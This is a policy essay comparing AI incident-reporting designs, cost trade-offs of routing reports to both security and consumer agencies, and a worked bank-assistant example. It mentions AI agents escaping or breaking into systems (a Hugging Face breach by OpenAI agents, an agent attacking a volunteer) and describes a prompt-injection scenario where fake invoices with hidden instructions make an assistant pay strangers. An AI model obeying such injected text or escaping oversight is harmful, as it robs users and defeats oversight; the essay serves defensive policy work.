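These figures are a strong reason to send reports of AI misuse to security agencies quickly, but a weaker reason to send those agencies every other kind of AI incident. The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. A rise in criminal hacking also has little bearing on which authority should receive reports of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

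Security agencies also hold evidence that nobody else has. Intelligence analysts helped identify the Russian influence campaigns that no AI developer had detected, and Britain's cyber agency learned about the cryptographic weaknesses through classified channels. A consumer regulator working alone could investigate a foreign operation for months and still mistake it for unrelated scams.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega makes one of the fullest cases for a reporting system devoted to security. Ortega proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, explaining why the model poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack. Anything that later weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government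 agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega leaves out other harms to keep the burden small for developers whose systems pose no such threat. This is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, provided another system covers the other harms. The proposal mainly concerns publicly released models, so it would have missed several of the 2026 break-ins unless the government had extended it to testing, a possibility Ortega mentions.

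His models for the system come from aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, where accidents can kill thousands of people. Most of the American bodies he cites, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board, are civilian, and the transportation board publishes its findings on crashes. A threat can therefore be grave enough to justify a 24-hour deadline and strong powers without being handed to an intelligence agency or classified.

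### When a threat looks like a defect

The opposite mistake also happened in 2026. OpenAI, Services Australia and Anthropic each treated a break-in at first as a technical or operational fault, because a harmless explanation came naturally to the staff who happened to be looking.

Calling an incident a defect tends to end the investigation. The company fixes the fault, restarts the system and perhaps overwrites the logs, while an attacker who caused the fault moves on to another target. Suppose hackers altered a hospital's scanning software so that it missed some tumors. The hospital would probably report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration, whose main reporting categories do not include sabotage. The agency has an arrangement with the Department of Homeland Security to share information about weaknesses in medical devices, but someone would first have to suspect an attack.

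CISA would be well placed to catch this kind of mistake because it deals with both the victims of attacks and software makers. But it was "nowhere to be seen" when the White House announced its AI task force in October, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). An administration can give security officials more control over AI and still leave out the agency a hospital would be most likely to call.

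## How could one report reach both kinds of authority?

A hospital with a faulty scanning program has to choose whom to tell before anyone knows whether hackers caused the fault. Fischer and Presta observe that companies likewise decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent escapes. They would have less to decide if they could file one report and the government sent copies to every agency that needed them. None of the main proposals for AI incident reporting guarantees this, but several contain useful parts of such a system.

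### Seven design choices

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organization, compared reporting systems in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reduces the design of any such system to seven choices:

1. the goal, which is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
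2. who sends reports and who receives them;
3. the type of incident, which may concern safety, security or rights;
4. how far the risk has developed, from a dormant weakness through a near-miss to actual harm;
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
6. who may know the reporter's identity;
7. what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or penalizing it.

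A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will volunteer very little. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. This is a serious objection to a shared report, since a consumer regulator mainly wants accountability, while an emergency response team mainly wants to learn enough to warn others. But the objection is more about how agencies use a report than how they receive it, so two agencies can read the same first page and then work under different rules.

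### The main proposals

Ortega's regime would require developers to report anything that weakens their national security case. It has three phases: preparation, rapid response and "hardening defenses". Agency staff would monitor a phone line or mailbox around the clock and coordinate any emergency response.

Ortega gives an example in which an attacker uses an AI model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering this, and the agency warns the grid operator and gives the police the attacker's internet addresses. Twenty days later, the agency obtains the full logs, finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak, and requires developers to test their models against similar ones. It is sensible for the agency to warn the operator before it finishes investigating. But if the attacker had used the same jailbreak to defraud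 pensioners, the developer would have had to report it only if it weakened a claim about national security. Developers would also have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each developer's set of claims before the model's release.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a proposal from the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, would have company staff and outside testers report dangerous capabilities before any incident occurs. One such capability is a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws by itself. An office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would coordinate the reports and pass each one to an agency with the right expertise. CISA would handle hacking, for example, and the Department of Energy would be a natural choice for nuclear weapons. The proposal also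 covers manipulation and loss of control, but not ordinary consumer harm.

FAS estimates that the coordinating office would need $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That is modest for a few dangerous discoveries. But even at $8,000 each, 20,000 reports of minor test failures would cost $160 million, so a system that accepted them would need a much cheaper way to screen them first.

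*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), also published by FAS, proposes a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST. It would use the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards, so it could accept a report about a biased hiring program as well as one about a weapon. The hub's staff could share reports with CISA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, but would not have to. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who let the hub circulate a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports, giving companies a reason to contribute as well as read. The hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

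Lee Dixon and Frase would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports in a "federated" system. A central authority would set the minimum content of a report, and each agency would adapt it to its own sector. They warn that in American health care, states adopted a common list of serious medical errors in different ways, which made national figures difficult to compile. They also want AI systems to have something like a flight recorder, which could save a snapshot of a model's technical data during an incident. A follow-up from CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published their paper, sets out standard components that agencies could use as a template. A common form would let a bank regulator and CISA compare their reports, but it would not by itself make either agency send a report to the other.

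The newest proposal, which GovAI published in September 2026, responds to the year's break-ins. Its seven recommendations are to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near-misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses;
4. make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it;
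5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out legal protections for candid, early reports;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the most obvious gap, since California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Better tracing would help when nobody knows who operates an agent, as with the one that publicly attacked a software volunteer.

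| Proposal | Recipient | Trigger | Confidentiality | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security regime | One government agency | An event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case | The agency shares details with police and likely targets | Containment, investigation and binding orders |
| Early warning coordinator | Bureau of Industry and Security, then a lead agency | Discovery of a dangerous capability | Exemptions from public records requests | Working groups prepare defenses |
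| Voluntary hub | Probably NIST | Any OECD incident or hazard | Only the hub's staff need know the reporter; redacted copies circulate | Analysis of patterns and optional referral |
| Federated system | Government agencies or other independent bodies | Incidents that rules specify, plus voluntary and citizen reports | Each sector adapts the rules to its privacy needs | An independent board investigates significant cases |
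| GovAI's recommendations | Mainly the existing state and EU recipients | Incidents and near-misses, including those before release | Trial protections for early reports | Independent investigation, repairs and shared lessons |

Of these, only the hub's design lists both a security agency and a consumer agency as possible recipients of the same report. The hub would be much more useful if it had GovAI's mandatory trigger and shared reports according to a fixed rule instead of at its staff's discretion.

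### How to share a report without sharing everything

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center shows that a single intake can work. It takes reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and routes each one to the relevant agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Railroad Administration, as Wei and Heim describe. An AI intake could go further and automatically send a report to a consumer agency and CISA at the same time if customers had lost money and there was any sign of an outsider's involvement. The EU's proposed single entry point for cyber incidents follows a similar idea.

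A shared intake could also connect reports from different companies. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for better information-sharing requirements. OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the attackers until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An official with reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner, if OpenAI had reported the trouble on its own servers.

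The two agencies need different levels of detail. A company could name the product, describe the harm and tell users what to do in an unclassified summary, and put working jailbreaks, unrepaired flaws and evidence about suspects in a restricted annex. The consumer agency would receive the summary immediately and could request relevant parts of the annex, while the security agency would receive both. The company should finish the summary before intelligence officials add anything, so that nobody has to declassify it later. The officials could still classify their own additions.

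Sometimes even the summary has to be withheld from the public for a while, for example if naming the product would lead attackers to an unfixed flaw. A temporary delay like the SEC's would work, as long as it restricted only publication. A flaw that the developer can't fix might justify renewing the delay several times, but an official would have to give a reason each time.

Automatic copying depends on what the company knew when it filed the report. A duty to refer would cover what agencies discover later. For example, an investigator at the consumer agency who found the same hidden instructions in complaints about three different products would have to tell CISA within a day or so. A CISA analyst who found that an attack was costing consumers money would have to tell the consumer agency.

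Someone also has to work out why the AI system behaved as it did, which is a separate job from winning refunds or catching an attacker. Wei and Heim attribute some of the cooperation the National Transportation Safety Board receives to its lack of regulatory power and its practice of letting outside experts and the parties take part in its investigations. An AI investigator would need to examine the company's decisions as well as the model. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that describing OpenAI's agents as "going rogue" obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the Hugging Face breach possible.

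Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees', and that OpenAI supports the mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act. But a company can narrow a voluntary promise when an investigation becomes embarrassing. An investigator with legal authority to demand logs and interview staff would be in a much stronger position.

### When is it worth informing both?

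Sending every report to two agencies takes up staff time and gives more people a chance to leak it. A simple cost comparison shows when that is worthwhile. The numbers are only an illustration, in arbitrary units, and do not estimate real costs. Let:

- *p* be the chance that a report has security importance;
- *M* be the cost of missing that importance;
- *W* be the cost of wrongly keeping a consumer matter secret;
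- *D* be the cost of informing both agencies.

Suppose *p* = 0.1, *M* = 100, *W* = 5 and *D* = 2. The expected costs are then:

- **Consumer agency only:** *pM* = 0.1 × 100 = 10
- **Security agency only:** (1 − *p*)*W* = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- **Both:** *D* = 2

Informing both is cheapest here, but the ranking changes with *p*.

| Chance of security importance | Consumer only | Security only | Both | Cheapest |
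|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Consumer only |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | Both |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | Both |
| 70% | 70 | 1.5 | 2 | Security only |

Informing only the consumer channel has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below *D*/*M*, which is 2%. Informing only the security channel has the lowest when *p* is above 1 − *D*/*W*, which is 60%. Between those points, informing both is best. The wide range helps because an official reading a first report can seldom estimate *p* precisely. To choose both, the official only has to judge that the chance of a security connection is neither very small nor clearly above 50%.

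Changing the other numbers can also change which option is best. With *p* at 10%, consumer-only routing becomes best if *M* falls below 20, and security-only routing becomes best if *W* falls below about 2.2. At the same *p*, informing both stops being best once *D* exceeds 4.5. If *D* rises above *MW*/(*M* + *W*), or about 4.8, informing both isn't the best option at any value of *p*.

The formula favors the security channel slightly too much because it counts the loss from secrecy only when a report has no security importance. Customers may need a warning about a foreign attack just as much as about a defect. If secrecy causes a loss of 5 in both situations, security-only routing always causes a loss of 5, and informing both authorities causes a smaller loss even when an attack is certain. Very dangerous technical details could still justify secrecy, but those details belong in the annex.

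### A bank assistant that pays the wrong people

Harm to consumers and harm to national security are likely to overlap in finance. Matias and Zhang report that developers designed many agent tools for finance and business, and that half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were meant to operate in unconstrained environments.

Suppose an American bank offers an AI assistant that reads customers' bills and pays them. On a Monday, 40 customers find that it has sent a total of $60,000 to people they don't know. The bank turns off the payment feature, and its engineers blame a software update from the weekend.

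Lee Dixon and Frase note that banks must already notify their federal regulator of certain cyber incidents within 36 hours. But a bank that thinks it has a defect affecting 40 accounts may decide the rule doesn't apply. It would probably refund the money and reverse the update without telling any security agency.

Under the shared system, the bank files one report on Tuesday and describes the event as a suspected defect. The form also has a factual question about whether the money went to accounts the customers had never paid before. A "yes" is enough to send copies to the bank's regulator, the state attorney general's consumer office and CISA, so nobody at the bank has to allege an attack.

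On Wednesday the consumer office publishes a short notice telling customers to check recent payments, and the bank starts issuing refunds. CISA cannot do much yet. On Friday a second bank reports similar transfers by a different assistant that uses the same model. A CISA analyst sees that two of the receiving accounts appear in both reports and tells the regulators and the consumer office, as the duty to refer requires. CISA also warns both banks and the model's developer.

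A week later, the developer finds the cause. Someone had emailed the customers fake invoices with hidden instructions to send money. This is prompt injection, so the event doesn't count as a control incident under the US guidance. An agency that dealt only with control incidents might close the case. Here, the banks instead amend their reports, putting the hidden text in the annex and adding a sentence to the summary that advises customers not to let the assistant open invoices from unknown senders.

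Six weeks after the first transfers, the FBI and the intelligence agencies trace the scheme to a group working for a foreign government. They classify the finding because it depends on an intercepted message. The bank's customers keep their refunds, and the warning stays public. An official approves a 30-day restriction on publishing the hidden text and renews it once, until the developer has a reliable defense.

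If the report had reached only consumer protection authorities, each bank might have kept looking for a bug in its own software while the attackers moved on to a third bank. Customers might have left the assistant switched on for weeks if only security authorities had received it. The shared system still couldn't protect the first 40 customers, who lost money before anyone could report the problem, and the match would have taken longer if the attackers had used new accounts for each bank.

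### Leaks, duplication, self-incrimination and silence

Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. Suppose wider sharing raises the chance of a serious leak by one percentage point, and the leak would cause a loss of 300 on the illustrative scale. That raises *D* from 2 to 5, and informing both authorities no longer has the lowest expected loss at any value of *p*. The intake should therefore store annexes separately from summaries, limit access to a few people and record who opens them. A leaked summary might embarrass the bank it describes, but it would not show anyone how to repeat the attack.

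Two agencies might also ask the same engineer the same questions while she is trying to stop the transfers. A single case number would reduce this duplication. So would a lead agency for each task, as in the 2016 directive on cyberattacks, but with the consumer office in charge of refunds. The bank would still have to file several reports unless its regulators agreed to accept the shared one. CIRCIA's exception for similar reports depends on such agreements, so agencies should negotiate them before the AI intake opens.

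Some duplication is useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the Federal Aviation Administration's database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. An intake for AI incidents could likewise merge a customer's report with the bank's, since the customer might remember an odd invoice that the bank had never seen.

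Self-incrimination is harder to deal with. In US law, an engineer can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. A company has no such right, but it can still write a vague report or keep fewer records. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

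IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests both protecting companies from liability for taking part in reporting and penalizing them for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Independent auditors could help detect misreporting. The penalties matter because protection alone would reward a bank for filing a report with almost no information. In the example, protection like CIRCIA's would cover the bank's mistaken theory about its update, but not the payment records.

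Protection doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential reporting system modeled on aviation's and also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 American railroads joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. This is a good reason to require reports of at least the more serious incidents.

A mandate needs precise wording, because companies look for exceptions. Wei and Heim describe Kesari's 2023 study of laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. On average, the laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1%. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A bank would find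 it harder to evade a factual question about unfamiliar accounts than a question about whether it had suffered a "security incident".

Agencies may also fail to pass reports on. FAS found that the Bureau of Industry and Security shared limited information with other parts of the government, even though it received reports about dangerous AI capabilities. Wei and Heim write that regulators may also avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad. Automatic copying helps with the first problem because it happens before an official can hold a report back.

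Informing both agencies doesn't ensure that the security agency reads its copy of a report, since a busy agency might well treat a copy as somebody else's responsibility. If *q* is the chance that it ignores its copy, informing both agencies costs *D* + *qpM*, or 2 + 10*q* with the original numbers. If the agency ignores a quarter of its copies, the cost is 4.5, the same as sending reports to the security agency alone and having it read all of them.

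The intake could require each agency to acknowledge a report within 24 hours, and alert a senior official if an agency missed the deadline. An inspector general could publish the number of late acknowledgments without revealing what the reports contained. The intake should also give the company and any known victims a list of the agencies that received the report, so they know whom to call if nothing happens.
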